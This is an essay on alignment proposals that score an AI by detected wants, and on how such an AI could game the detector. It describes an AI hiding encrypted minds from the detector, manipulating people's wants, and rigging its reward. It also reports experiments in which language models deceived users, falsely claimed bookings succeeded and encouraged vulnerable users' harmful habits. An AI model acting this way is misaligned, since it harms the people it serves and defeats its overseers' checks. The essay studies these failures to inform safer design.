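jessicata (2025), in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, argues that it probably does. The central steps are these:

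1. A digital computer running the right program can be conscious.
2. Encrypting the program makes no difference as long as the key is close by. Imagine a company that uses brain simulations as workers, encrypts them while they work and decrypts the results. It would be strange if the company got all the work, perhaps including essays about consciousness, without any experience having taken place.
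3. Moving the key a centimetre further away makes no difference either, and enough centimetres add up to a light year.
4. Destroying the distant key makes no difference, because what happens a light year away cannot immediately affect what the computer is doing here.

If all this is right, a mind can exist that nobody could find in a feasible amount of time, even if they knew the universe's complete present physical state. No practical detector that works from the physical state could then be guaranteed to find every patient.

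Each step is open to challenge. Mathematicians have not proved that unbreakable encryption of this kind is possible, though most experts believe it is. Consciousness may also require more than the right program. Aaronson explores the idea that a conscious system must continually amplify microscopic events into lasting records, in a way that no outsider could copy or predict. Ordinary computers wouldn't meet this condition, with or without encryption. He doesn't claim that the idea is true, only that it would resolve many puzzles. *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated* (2020) draws the opposite conclusion from jessicata's. It uses a simplified form of the encryption to argue that no algorithm can generate experiences like a typical human's. If either view is right, a detector couldn't miss an encrypted human-like mind, because digital computers couldn't have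 human-like minds at all.

In the discussion of the essay, one reader wondered whether encryption hides as much as it appears to, since it only translates one set of states into another. An observer who can find a mind by modelling causes and effects might find the same pattern in the encrypted states. jessicata replied that finding it would probably take an infeasible amount of computation. This seems right if the encryption is secure, because a practical way to recover the pattern would break the encryption.

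Another reader proposed leaving out consciousness and imagining a simulated robot that senses its surroundings and reasons about them. If the robot also pursues goals, it is an agent by most definitions, and an agency detector would miss it whether or not it feels anything.

If an optimizer scored on the average needed digital workers and couldn't easily keep them satisfied, it could hide them from the detector by running them under such encryption and decrypting only their output. Homomorphic encryption makes computation far slower, so this might rarely be worthwhile. But the AI wouldn't need perfect secrecy, so it could instead write the workers' minds in a format unlike anything the detector's designers had seen and run them at full speed.

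### AI systems that show no wants

Builders of AI systems could also train them not to display wants. DeTure (2026), in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, asked 115 language models, in about 40 conversations each, which creative writing prompt they would choose purely for their own enjoyment. The models denied having preferences in 11.4% of their first answers, but models in the Qwen 3.5 family did so in 82–95% of theirs. Denials also depended heavily on the wording of the question. Kimi-K2.5 denied having preferences only 2.5% of the time, but when a later survey asked about the quality of its thinking, it denied having experiences every time.

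DeTure attributes the denials to training and regards them as systematic misrepresentation. The study can't establish that, because it doesn't show that any of the models has wants that it could misrepresent. It is also a single preprint by an independent researcher, and a language model did most of the labelling. It does suggest that a model's answers depend heavily on who trained it and how one asks. Answers from a model trained to claim preferences would be just as uninformative, so a wants detector that relied on such answers would be easy to manipulate in either direction.

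Building a system without wants is different from hiding the wants of one that has them. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) considers whether training an AI is like brainwashing or more like educating a child, and points out that no AI system exists without training. So a developer who trains a system is not simply altering an existing patient. The detector misses nobody if the system never forms wants, but it may miss a patient if the system forms them early in training and later learns not to show them. The finished systems could behave identically, and an AI scored on total shortfall would get the same score for building either, because neither adds to the shortfall.

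### Whether a lower threshold would help

Making the detector less strict would help it recognize patients who fall just short of the threshold, but it would also let in more fakes. Hiding someone like Cora would become harder, because the AI would have to impair her more severely before the detector stopped registering her. But if hiding her still increased the AI's reward, she would end up in a worse state than under the stricter detector. Replacing the threshold with a sliding weight doesn't remove the incentive to weaken her either. Halving Cora's weight raises the weighted average from 0.67 to 0.76, so the AI gains from every loss of capacity, however small.

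The harm from admitting fakes depends on how the score is calculated. Suppose the score is an average and the looser detector accepts a thousand satisfied devices. Raising Cora's satisfaction from 0.2 to 0.9 used to add 0.23 to the score and now adds 0.0007. The AI therefore has almost no reason to help her, even though the detector registers her.

A low threshold is much safer when the score is the total shortfall, because satisfied devices add nothing to the shortfall and the AI gains nothing by building them. The main drawback is that the detector may register thermostats and other existing non-patients as having unmet wants, and the AI would use resources on them that could have gone to Cora. The total shortfall also rewards hiding people more than the other scores do, so the designers would be relying on the low threshold to make hiding difficult.

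No single threshold covers every case. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) notes that different theories point to different markers of consciousness, and that philosophers dispute whether those markers mean anything in an AI. Lowering the threshold for one marker does little for a being who lacks that marker. The brain-injury study suggests that adding a different kind of test may help more. Among unresponsive patients who had both functional MRI and EEG, 36 of 79 (46%) followed commands on at least one, compared with 24 of 162 (15%) among those who had only one test. The patients who had both tests may have differed in other ways, so the second test may not explain the whole gap. But the two tests agreed barely more often than chance would predict, as we would expect if each detects people the other misses. Bodien and colleagues add that patients' awareness may also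 have fluctuated between tests.

Neither approach would find an encrypted mind. To include it, the detector would have to count every computation it couldn't read, and most of those would be things like encrypted bank records. The wants detector would also find no wants in them, so the designers would have to make up a satisfaction score for each.

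## Changing wants so that they are easier to satisfy

Even if the detector detects everyone and identifies their wants correctly, an AI can raise its score by changing people's wants to ones that are easier to satisfy, and then satisfying them. The people really are satisfied afterwards, so the detector's report of high satisfaction is accurate. Hibbard conceded this mistake in 2012.

Suppose there are 100 people, the AI has 1,100 units of resources, and meeting one person's wants takes 100 units. The AI can satisfy 11 people. But if it can use 10 units to change a person's wants and 1 unit to meet the new ones, it can satisfy all 100. If it gets one point for each satisfied person, its score rises from 11 to 100, although nobody gets what they originally wanted.

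An AI with more resources could still gain from changing people's wants. With 10,000 units it could satisfy everyone as they are, but changing their wants first would leave 8,900 units for something else, such as creating satisfied digital minds. Most wants also recur. If satisfying the old wants takes 100 units a year and satisfying the new ones takes 1, even a change that uses 1,000 units would save that much in a little over ten years.

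### Wants that shrink to fit poor circumstances

People's wants sometimes become easier to satisfy without anybody planning it. The philosopher Jon Elster used the term adaptive preferences for wants that adjust to what is available. He named his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* after the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. On his account, the person doesn't intend this adjustment, unlike a Stoic who trains himself to want less. Elster saw this as a problem for utilitarianism, because if a lack of options has shaped people's wants, satisfying those wants is a poor test of how well society treats them.

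Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She described women in southern India who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but who apparently felt no anger about it until a government programme encouraged them to think about their situation. Before the programme, a wants detector in their village might have reported, perhaps correctly, that the women had few unmet wants.

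An AI could exploit this without giving anything up. If it satisfies 11 people and ignores the other 89 for long enough, some of the 89 may stop wanting what they can't have, which will raise the score.

Nussbaum concluded that governments should consider both how satisfied people are and what they are able to do and be, such as whether they can live in good health. An AI scored only on such capabilities would gain nothing by lowering people's expectations. But somebody has to list the capabilities that count, and a list that suits humans would not suit an octopus or a digital mind.

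Not all adaptation is bad. A climber who becomes paralysed may come to care less about mountains and more about chess, and it would be odd to discount her love of chess. Elster suggested that a person's want isn't the product of a lack of alternatives if she is free to do otherwise. The climber fails this test, since she can't go back to climbing. It may be more useful to ask whether somebody could have removed the limit but left it in place because her adjustment suited them. An AI would have wronged her if it could have cured her paralysis but didn't because her wish to play chess was easier to satisfy.

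### Telling manipulation from teaching

Almost any help changes what people want. A child who learns to read, for example, starts wanting books. So designers can't simply forbid the AI to change wants. They need a rule that permits teaching and honest persuasion but forbids, say, a drug that makes people content to sit in an empty room.

Designers could require a person's approval before the AI changes their wants. This would rule out the drug, but it would also rule out a teacher getting a reluctant pupil to love mathematics, and small children cannot give informed approval to the wants they will have as adults. Requiring approval afterwards would allow the lessons, because the pupil is glad of them, but it could also allow the drug, which can make people glad they took it.

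Another possible rule restricts the method of influence to true information that people can assess for themselves. This would allow a doctor to show a smoker accurate figures on lung cancer but would forbid the drug. Puberty is harder to classify, because it changes people's wants without giving them reasons, yet nobody has manipulated them. The rule also has a loophole, because an AI could tell people only those truths that push them towards wants that are easier to satisfy.

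*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far and how fast an AI can change a person's preferences. Designers would compare the preferences the person is likely to have under the AI with those they would have under some baseline policy, and cap the difference over a given period. A cap would limit the damage from any one mistake. But it treats a good teacher and a manipulator alike if they change someone's preferences equally, and even a small change can make a person much easier to satisfy. Somebody who comes to prefer a video call to a visit has hardly changed, but the call may take a hundredth of the resources to provide.

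Another test is about motive, and asks whether the influencer would have made the change with nothing to gain from it. A teacher usually would, but an advertiser wouldn't. A sincere fanatic would also pass, so the test doesn't settle whether a change is good. But it may be the most practical test for an AI, because its designers control what it is rewarded for, even if they can't define manipulation.

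### Which version of a person to serve

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, express the problem mathematically. In the usual model of an AI's task, the world is in a state $s$, the AI takes an action $a$, and a fixed reward function scores the result. They add the person's cognitive state $\theta$, which includes preferences, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the AI's actions affect which one comes next:

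$$P(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

In the main example, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further exposure at 100, so his ratings add up to a positive total from the third exposure onwards. Before the first exposure, Bob wants the AI never to do this, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, but once converted he wants it always to do so. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet. His AI could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life and rate every step at −10.

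To score a whole history, designers add up $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ over time, and they have to choose which $\theta$ to use at each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight approaches:

| Whose judgement counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The AI converts Bob if it plans more than two steps ahead |
| The person at the end | The AI converts Bob even if there is only one step |
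| The person at the start | If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the AI keeps him one. It also makes Derek a miserable poet |
| The person as they would have become without the AI | The AI still pushes Derek into poetry, and can't help anyone's wants improve beyond their natural course |
| The person at each moment, but the AI may not alter how their wants develop | In most of the examples, the AI may only do nothing |
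| The person at each moment, with an AI that looks one step ahead | The AI is less capable and still uses clickbait, which pays off at once and disappoints later |
| One version chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and serving it can still turn the person into someone else, as with Derek |
| Every version the person could become | Often, the AI may only do nothing |

The last approach requires that

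$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta,$$

where $EU_\theta$ is the expected total reward as judged in state $\theta$, $\pi$ is the AI's policy and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one that no other improves on for some versions without being worse for others. This guarantees that no version of the person would be better off without the AI. But a strange state of mind that somebody could reach, and never will, has a veto over everything the AI might do for them.

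Carroll and colleagues also prove a general form of the point about recurring wants, for worlds with two possible sets of wants and a one-way change between them. An AI that scores each moment by the person's wants at that moment will make the change if it plans far enough ahead and the changed person would be more satisfied, on average in the long run, than the unchanged person could ever be. Planning over a shorter period removes this incentive in some cases, but it also keeps the AI from accounting for later harm, such as the harm from clickbait.

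The most important result may be that we can't tell from the numbers whether an influence is wrong. Carroll and colleagues observe that a different story about the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem desirable. Suppose the −100 is a child's rating of a first piano lesson, and the 100s are ratings by the musician the child becomes. Many people would approve of the lessons. A rule based only on the ratings must treat the child and Bob alike, so a wants detector would have to report more than wants and satisfaction for anyone to tell the two cases apart.

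These are toy examples, chosen to show that each approach can fail, so they don't show how often it would. They also assume that the AI already knows everybody's wants and how those wants would change. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves. But the friends and doctors who do this have limited power and don't search systematically for the easiest way to please someone, so their success is less reassuring about an optimizer.

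### When an AI steers what it learns

An AI that is still learning what to aim for can have a related incentive. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking brings a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If both parents agree, asking either one reveals the answer. But if the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask.

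Armstrong and colleagues describe a learning process by the probability it gives each reward function $R$ after a complete history $h$ of actions and observations. The process is riggable if the AI's policy $\pi$ affects the average reward function that it can expect to end up with:

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R.$$

It is uninfluenceable if the right goal depends only on what the world is like, so that the AI's actions can reveal it but not determine it. If $\mu$ stands for a possible world, this means that

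$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h).$$

A riggable process can make an AI do something that is worse by every goal it is considering. Suppose asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1 point, whichever career is right. The reward then falls from 10 to 9 if banking is right, and from 1 to 0 if medicine is right. The child asks her anyway, because 9 points as a banker is more than 1 point as a doctor.

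Changing people's wants is wasteful in the same way. In the example with 100 people, the AI spends 1,000 of its 1,100 units on the changes. Those 1,000 units do nothing to satisfy the old wants, and they aren't needed to satisfy the new ones, which takes only 100 units. The change increases the AI's reward only because the AI's choice determines which wants count.

An AI with a riggable goal may also avoid learning. Armstrong and colleagues trained a simulated agent in a small grid where both parents would say "doctor" if asked, and the agent in effect knew this. It never asked them, so its official goal remained an even mixture of the two careers, and it went straight for the banker's money. It earned 4.9 points by its own calculation, but −0.1 by the goal it would have learned.

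Even if a process is unriggable, an AI may be able to make its reward easier to earn. Suppose a coin toss decides which colour an AI plays in a game of chess, and the AI earns a point if that colour wins. Before the toss, the AI can arrange to earn the point if its opponent's colour wins instead. Each colour is still equally likely to be the one that earns the AI a point, so the process is unriggable. But the AI now earns its point by losing, which is much easier.

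Armstrong and colleagues propose defining the AI's goal by what would have happened without the AI. If the goal is whatever somebody writes in an envelope an hour from now, the AI can write the message itself. If the goal is what that person would have written had the AI stayed switched off, forging the message achieves nothing. The AI could likewise serve the wants that people would have had without it or, more simply, wants recorded at the start. But this remedy doesn't help Derek, who would have longed to be a poet anyway. Armstrong and colleagues also note that a learning process which humans can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so designers who remove the incentive to manipulate may also lose the chance to correct a mistake.

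### Leaving changed wants out of the score

Designers could let people's wants change but give the AI no credit for the change. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) develops this idea for "delicate" parts of the world, where it is hard to say what one wants and easy to do harm through deliberate influence. Its main examples are people's preferences and political beliefs.

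Normally, an action $a$ gets the score $U(a, Z_a)$, where $Z_a$ is the delicate part of the world after the action. A path-specific objective replaces this with

$$U(a, Z_{\bar a}),$$

where $\bar a$ is some default action. The AI therefore evaluates everything else its action does as if people's wants had developed as they would have under the default. In the example with 100 people, spending 10 units on changing somebody's wants no longer earns anything, so the AI satisfies 11 people as they are.

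Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way is worth 1 point and the short way is worth 10, but a person standing beside a river is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. With a path-specific objective that treats the person's position as delicate, the agent calculates as if the person were still on the path, and goes the long way. But if it acts at random a tenth of the time and pushes the person in by accident, it then deliberately takes the short way. Similarly, an AI with this objective would not try to make people want less, but it would take advantage if they came to want less as a side effect of something else it did.

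The method is therefore safe only if harm is unlikely when nobody is aiming for it, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They tested the method in a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article, where users became more interested in whatever the service showed them. Path-specific training slowed this drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. A service that predicts tastes accurately keeps showing people the same topics, which strengthens those tastes whether or not the service gains from the change.

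$Z_{\bar a}$ is also difficult to calculate. Beyond a single step, no experiment can measure the effects that the method needs to separate, so designers have to rely on a simulation or further assumptions. They also have to decide which parts of the world are delicate. For an AI that runs a whole society, almost everything it does would affect what people want, and the stability condition seems very unlikely to hold.

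### Experiments on people and on simulated users

Some of the best evidence that AI systems can change what real people want comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with its user, for example by joking or claiming to have feelings. In one trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

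By the end, people who had talked to the relationship-seeking versions scored about 6 points higher, on a 100-point scale, for wanting AI companionship in future than people who had talked to the relationship-avoiding ones. But the relationship-seeking versions' lead in how engaging people found them fell from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 in the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues found no benefit to emotional or social health. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation, which made no significant difference to how much they wanted AI companionship a month later.

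The effect is modest and relies on what people said they intended to do. The researchers also set the model's behaviour themselves, so the trial doesn't show that an optimizer would discover the same strategy. But an AI can very easily satisfy a want for its companionship, and a detector of wants would have measured the increase correctly.

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) describes an experiment with 200 Americans in which talking through a decision with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes temporarily shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns. An AI could benefit from even a temporary shift like this if it timed the detector's reading well.

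Changes in what people see or click on are weaker evidence that their wants have changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) explains that a recommender which underestimates somebody's interest in a topic rarely shows it to them, so it gets little data to correct the estimate. A temporary campaign to promote the topic can correct it, and the person's feed then stays different after the campaign ends, although their interest may have been there all along.

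Simulations let researchers check users' preferences directly. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) built simulated users who were more predictable, and therefore more engaged, when they had certain tastes. They compared a recommender that maximized immediate engagement with one that planned ahead. They then trained a third that also planned ahead but earned extra reward for items that suited users' original tastes and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations.

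| Recommender | Engagement | Value by original tastes | Value by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Planning ahead, with extra reward | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned ahead got the most engagement by shifting users toward tastes that were easier to satisfy. Its recommendations had slightly negative value by the users' original tastes. The extra reward prevented this but reduced engagement somewhat. The researchers deliberately built a world in which manipulating users would increase engagement, so the result shows what an optimizer does under those conditions, but not how common they are.

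Users may be able to partly protect themselves. In the mathematical model in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025), somebody who gradually clicks on fewer recommendations can limit the drift in their opinions better than somebody who clicks at a fixed rate, though they also see less content. Clicking less would help little against an AI that controls most of a person's surroundings.

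In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on approval from simulated users. In conversations resembling therapy, some users approved when the model encouraged a harmful habit such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to recognize them from what they revealed about themselves and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else proper advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model.

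Another of their tasks is much like the example with 100 people. A user asks the model to book a trip, but the booking tool returns an error, and users tend to react badly when they hear about it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the lying stopped, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for instance by asking whether they were sure about going to New York in such weather. Since it couldn't give users what they wanted, it earned approval by getting them to want something else. The users were also language models, so the experiment shows what an AI can learn to attempt, but not how often real people would change their minds.

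## Fixing the patients and their wants before the AI acts

The detector examines the world after the AI has acted on it, so the AI gains by building satisfied devices, hiding Cora or lowering her expectations. Designers could remove all three incentives by running the detector before they switch the AI on. The score would then cover only the agents who existed at that point, and would measure how well the world satisfies the wants they had then.

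Under this rule, a device built on the second day adds nothing to the sum. Cora's term stays in the sum even if the AI sedates her so deeply that no instrument detects her. The AI also gains nothing by talking her into wanting less, because her old wants still count. In Armstrong and colleagues' terminology, the goal is uninfluenceable because it depends only on a past the AI cannot change.

### Kosoy's protocol

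Kosoy's version is called Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance, or PreDCA. It builds on infra-Bayesian physicalism and has no channel through which people send the AI rewards, so there is no channel to tamper with. The AI considers many hypotheses about the universe and, for each one, does the following:

1. Find the programs that the universe is running, and pick out those that score highly on Kosoy's measure of agency.
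2. Among these agents, find the precursors. An agent is a precursor if it could have behaved in some way that would have kept the AI's program from ever running. The engineer who pressed the start button is one. So is her cat, which could have chewed through the power cable, and so are any aliens who could have invaded Earth long ago.
3. Classify the precursors to find the users, the people whom the AI should assist. The clues include how intelligent each precursor is and how closely it is connected to the AI. To measure closeness, the AI imagines one of the two acting at random and calculates how much information about those actions reaches the other, and how soon. The engineer sees every symbol on the screen at once, while a stranger might hear about it next week.
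4. Infer each user's utility function from the program that was running before the AI started, giving credit for competence and subtracting for complexity.
5. Combine these utility functions and choose the actions that do best by the result.

Closeness alone would not be enough to identify the user. Kosoy points out that without the second step, the AI could create a new agent and make it the nominal user. The second step prevents this because an agent whose existence depends on what the AI does can never be a precursor.

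The test for a precursor could overlook the person most responsible for the AI. If a hypothesis implies that the engineer pressed the button, supposing that she didn't contradicts the hypothesis, and the mathematics gives no usable answer. Kosoy suggests also applying the test to slightly vaguer versions of the hypothesis that leave the engineer's choice open, but lists major holes in the definition of a precursor among her main concerns.

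She also argues that the AI would gain nothing by taking humans apart, because this would not affect the programs that were running before the AI started. It would indeed leave the list and the wants on it unchanged, but whether the AI would leave people intact depends on whether the fourth step correctly inferred that they wanted to go on living as they were.

A reader of one summary of the protocol described how this inference could fail. A person's behaviour probably promotes certain chemical states of the brain about as well as it promotes the richer happiness the person would want on reflection. The AI would favour the chemical definition of happiness because it is shorter. If it were 20 bits shorter and the person's behaviour served both equally well, the odds would be about a million to one in its favour. An AI that pursued happiness in this chemical sense might keep people's brains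 in vats and use the rest of their bodies for something else.

### Hibbard's judges from the past

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, reaches a similar rule without a theory of which programs the universe runs. His first AI only observes, and builds a model of the world and the people in it. A second AI uses the model to decide what to do. For each possible future, it simulates every person on a list as they were at the start, lets them explore that future through an interactive display, and asks them to rate it from 0 to 1. Leaving out the probabilities, the score is

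$$U(\text{future}) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{d \in D} u_d^{\text{start}}(\text{future}),$$

where $D$ is a list of humans that the designers compile when the second AI starts, and $u_d^{\text{start}}$ is the rating that person $d$ would have given at that time. For a small child, a simulated parent or guardian gives the rating. Hibbard fixes both the date and the list so that the AI gains nothing by altering people or by creating new ones who are easier to please.

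Kosoy infers what people want from what they are good at bringing about, whereas Hibbard asks them. Asking works better for Dan, the chess player who wants to win and keeps losing, provided he answers honestly. But people rate each future from a short visit. An AI that searches every possible future for the highest rating will tend to find ones that impress visitors, and some of these may be bad to live in. The AI also supplies the software that displays the future, although the simulated person steers the visit. Hibbard grants that viewing a future is less accurate than experiencing it, but expects that people will generally give low ratings to catastrophes they can see.

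The method may also create patients who aren't on its list. If a detailed simulation of a person can suffer, then so can the simulated judges, and the AI would send vast numbers of them to look at terrible futures.

### When a simulator passes as the user

Soto (2022), in *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA*, worries most about false hypotheses. An AI that learns the laws of physics has to favour simple explanations, and one fairly simple explanation of its observations might be that a being in another universe is simulating ours. If that were true, the being could have prevented the AI from existing and might be more closely connected to it than the engineer is, so the AI would take the being for its user. The AI could make this mistake even if nobody is running a simulation, as long as it finds the hypothesis more plausible than the truth.

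Kosoy's first defence was a classifier, which the AI would use to discard any hypothesis with a precursor that was clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI. But she had no concrete plan for building a good enough classifier, and said it would need knowledge from outside computer science. Soto doubts that a model of human thinking would be precise enough, since the imagined simulators could closely resemble humans.

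Kosoy replied that she no longer thought such a model was necessary and proposed a threshold instead. Any agent connected to the AI closely enough would count as a user, and the AI would discard every hypothesis with no user or more than one. Soto asked whether a simulator could get inside the threshold and push the real user out, for example by adding tiny delays to the exchange between the user and the AI. Kosoy answered that a simulation has to reproduce that exchange to fit what the AI observes, and that a small delay would leave the user inside the threshold. The hypothesis would then contain two users, so the AI would discard it.

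Kosoy was more concerned that the simulation might contain only a rough copy of the user, too rough to register as an agent. The detector would then miss this patient in the AI's own model of the world, leaving the simulator as the only candidate for the user. She suggested that the AI could accept rough agents as possible users, or that any adequate rough copy might turn out to be an agent with similar goals, but said that settling this probably required more mathematics.

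Soto also argues that the protocol's first step doesn't identify which programs the universe is running. Suppose one program searches for a contradiction in a mathematical theory and another searches for a proof that there isn't one. If one succeeds, the other must fail, so a universe that runs only the first also contains information about the result of the second, and the test would report both. Soto wonders whether the AI might detect people who don't exist. Imagine a program that simulates a person, gives them a shock if the theory contains a contradiction, and outputs only whether they screamed. An ordinary search for a contradiction gives the same answer. Kosoy replies that even a simulated person involves many computations besides that one answer, and the AI would find no trace of the others. This reply seems right for people, but it may be less effective at ruling out nonexistent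 agents as simple as a thermostat.

More generally, Soto doubts that any procedure designed by humans could remove every bad hypothesis from such an enormous space. Kosoy answers that cryptographers also face endless possible attacks, yet can prove that a protocol withstands all of them under stated assumptions. She hopes to turn her informal arguments into a theorem of this kind. The comparison shows that a vast number of possible attacks doesn't by itself make defence impossible, but a cryptographer starts with an exact statement of what the attacker must not be able to do, and here the definitions of an agent and a user are still unfinished. Kosoy's later overview, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), renames the protocol Physicalist Superimitation and calls it "hypothesized".

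The threshold also makes the protocol less useful for a detector of all patients. It exposes false hypotheses because the AI expects exactly one user, so finding a second is a sign that something is wrong. A detector meant to find billions of patients can't use this check. If the AI serves only one user, everyone else depends on how much that user cares about them.

### Children, animals and mistakes in the first list

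Suppose Ella is born ten years after the AI starts with a list of Ann, Ben and Cora. Her own rating of the future doesn't count, so her misery matters to the AI only if it bothers someone on the list. If her misery would lower Ann's rating from 0.9 to 0.8 and leave the others' unchanged, the AI would accept it in exchange for anything that raised Ben's rating by more than 0.1. Most parents care far more than this about their own children. A child born in 300 years has less protection, because the people on the list can only imagine her. Even a child who was alive at the start may have little say, because her parents' opinions will still stand in for hers when she is forty if nobody updates Hibbard's function.

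Kosoy's rule oddly counts an animal as a precursor if it could have stopped the AI, regardless of how much the animal can suffer. The engineer's cat qualifies because it could have chewed the cable, but an octopus on a remote reef doesn't, because it could not have done anything to stop the AI. Being a precursor doesn't help the cat, because Kosoy's classifier is meant to label nonhuman agents in the AI's past "irrelevant". The precursor test probably also excludes newborn babies and the paralysed person, who could not have stopped the AI either.

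To include beings such as octopuses and paralysed people, designers could drop the requirement that a patient was able to stop the AI and ask only that the patient existed before a set date. The AI would still gain nothing by manufacturing patients, since it cannot make them exist before that date. But the designers would then need an agency detector that recognizes these beings, and the precursor test was not meant to provide one.

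A fixed list limits the harm from fakes. Suppose the detector mistakenly includes a million thermostats alongside eight billion people. The AI will waste some effort on the thermostats, but they make up only about one entry in 8,000, and it cannot add more. The detector only has to identify agents in a world that no optimizer has yet reshaped, as a biologist does, which is much easier than identifying them after the AI has acted. Fixing the inferred wants doesn't give the same protection, because the AI still uses them to judge futures unlike anything people have experienced, and it searches for the futures where errors in those wants most increase its reward.

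Missing someone is worse under this rule, because if the detector overlooks Cora on the first day, no later reading can add her. The AI also has no reason of its own to correct the mistake. Kosoy acknowledges the general problem that once her AI is confident it has identified its users, it will defer to them only as far as the inferred utility function requires. She hopes tools for inspecting the AI's reasoning would reduce the risk.

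The AI also has to infer the past from surviving evidence, such as photographs or the things people bought for their homes. One reader asked what would happen if somebody destroyed or faked this evidence. The reply was that tampering leaves physical traces, which any AI capable enough to be dangerous could find. The reader wondered whether the traces would always be sufficient, since a large explosion might destroy more than anyone could recover. The AI has no motive to deceive itself, because forging a person's diary doesn't change what that person wanted. But other people may have a motive to deceive it, and the AI could destroy evidence by accident while rebuilding a city. People who left few records would be the easiest to misread.

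### A person who changes her mind

Suppose that when the AI starts, Cora wants her daughter to marry within their religion. Over the next few years, Cora gets to know people of other faiths, thinks carefully and decides that she was wrong. An AI that serves her original wants may keep discouraging her daughter from marrying someone of another faith, even though both women now hope for the marriage.

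Kosoy doesn't regard this kind of lock-in as a serious concern, because if people today want future generations to make their own moral decisions, an AI that serves people's present wants will respect that. Soto agrees that this avoids the crudest kind of lock-in. But the AI infers people's wants from messy behaviour, and Soto doubts that it could always separate what people agree on from the quirks of their civilization, which might then shape the future permanently. In Cora's case, the outcome depends on whether the AI detects that she wants to be free to revise her opinion about marriage. A preference for simple utility functions could lead it to leave that want out.

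Hibbard takes the opposite view, that a frozen utility function is a bigger risk than one that evolves. He asks whether anyone would want today's world run according to the prejudices of past centuries. His AI would therefore relearn people's values at regular intervals. The humans already on the list would decide by consensus whom to add, so that new kinds of beings could join.

Updating helps both Cora and Ella, but it brings back some of the danger that the fixed date removed. Between updates, the AI judges every future by people's current values. If it foresees the next update, it can predict that people who change their minds will give it a successor with different values, which is usually a loss by the current ones. It would then have a reason to keep Cora from meeting anyone who might persuade her. Hibbard makes the updates part of the AI's design, so the AI doesn't choose whether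 they happen, but it can still influence what people believe at the time of an update.

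## Claimants who misreport or change their wants to gain resources

Even an AI that never tampers with the detector would face beings who do, because the detector's reading decides what each of them gets. Suppose Ann would mildly like a forest near her house. As a claimant, a being whose detected wants entitle it to a share of resources, she could get more for her forest in three ways:

- **Lying.** She tells the AI that she can't live without a forest.
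- **Acting a part.** She says nothing, but plants saplings every weekend and weeps at pictures of logging whenever the detector is watching.
- **Changing herself.** She trains herself, or takes a drug, until she really is desperate for a forest.

A detector that infers wants from brain activity ignores what claimants say, so lying to it doesn't work. But a claimant who learns which activity it classifies as longing can practise producing that activity, much as an actor recalls a painful memory in order to cry. Only a detector that no performance could fool would prevent this, and even that detector couldn't stop claimants from changing what they actually want, because its readings would then be correct.

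Most people can change their wants only slowly and partially, but a digital mind might do it by altering some numbers, and could copy itself just as easily.

### Intensity and headcount

Suppose Ann and Ben share some resources in proportion to how intensely they want them:

$$\text{Ann's share} = \frac{m_A}{m_A + m_B}.$$

If both intensities are 1, each gets half. If Ann raises hers to 9, she gets 90%, which gives Ben a reason to raise his. Suppose there are 100 units to share and each extra point of intensity uses up one unit. Both then have a reason to keep going until they reach 25. Each gets half, as at the start, but together they have used 48 of the 100 units to intensify their wants.

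The blog post *Use preferences and agency for ethics, not sentience* warns that any system which weighs wants by their intensity gives everyone a reason to become a utility monster. It also says that intensity is hard to measure. An animal that loves bananas and likes apples 10% less makes the same choice between them as an animal that is lukewarm about bananas and likes apples 10% less. One could measure how hard each animal works for a banana, but an animal that finds work easy would look keener than it is.

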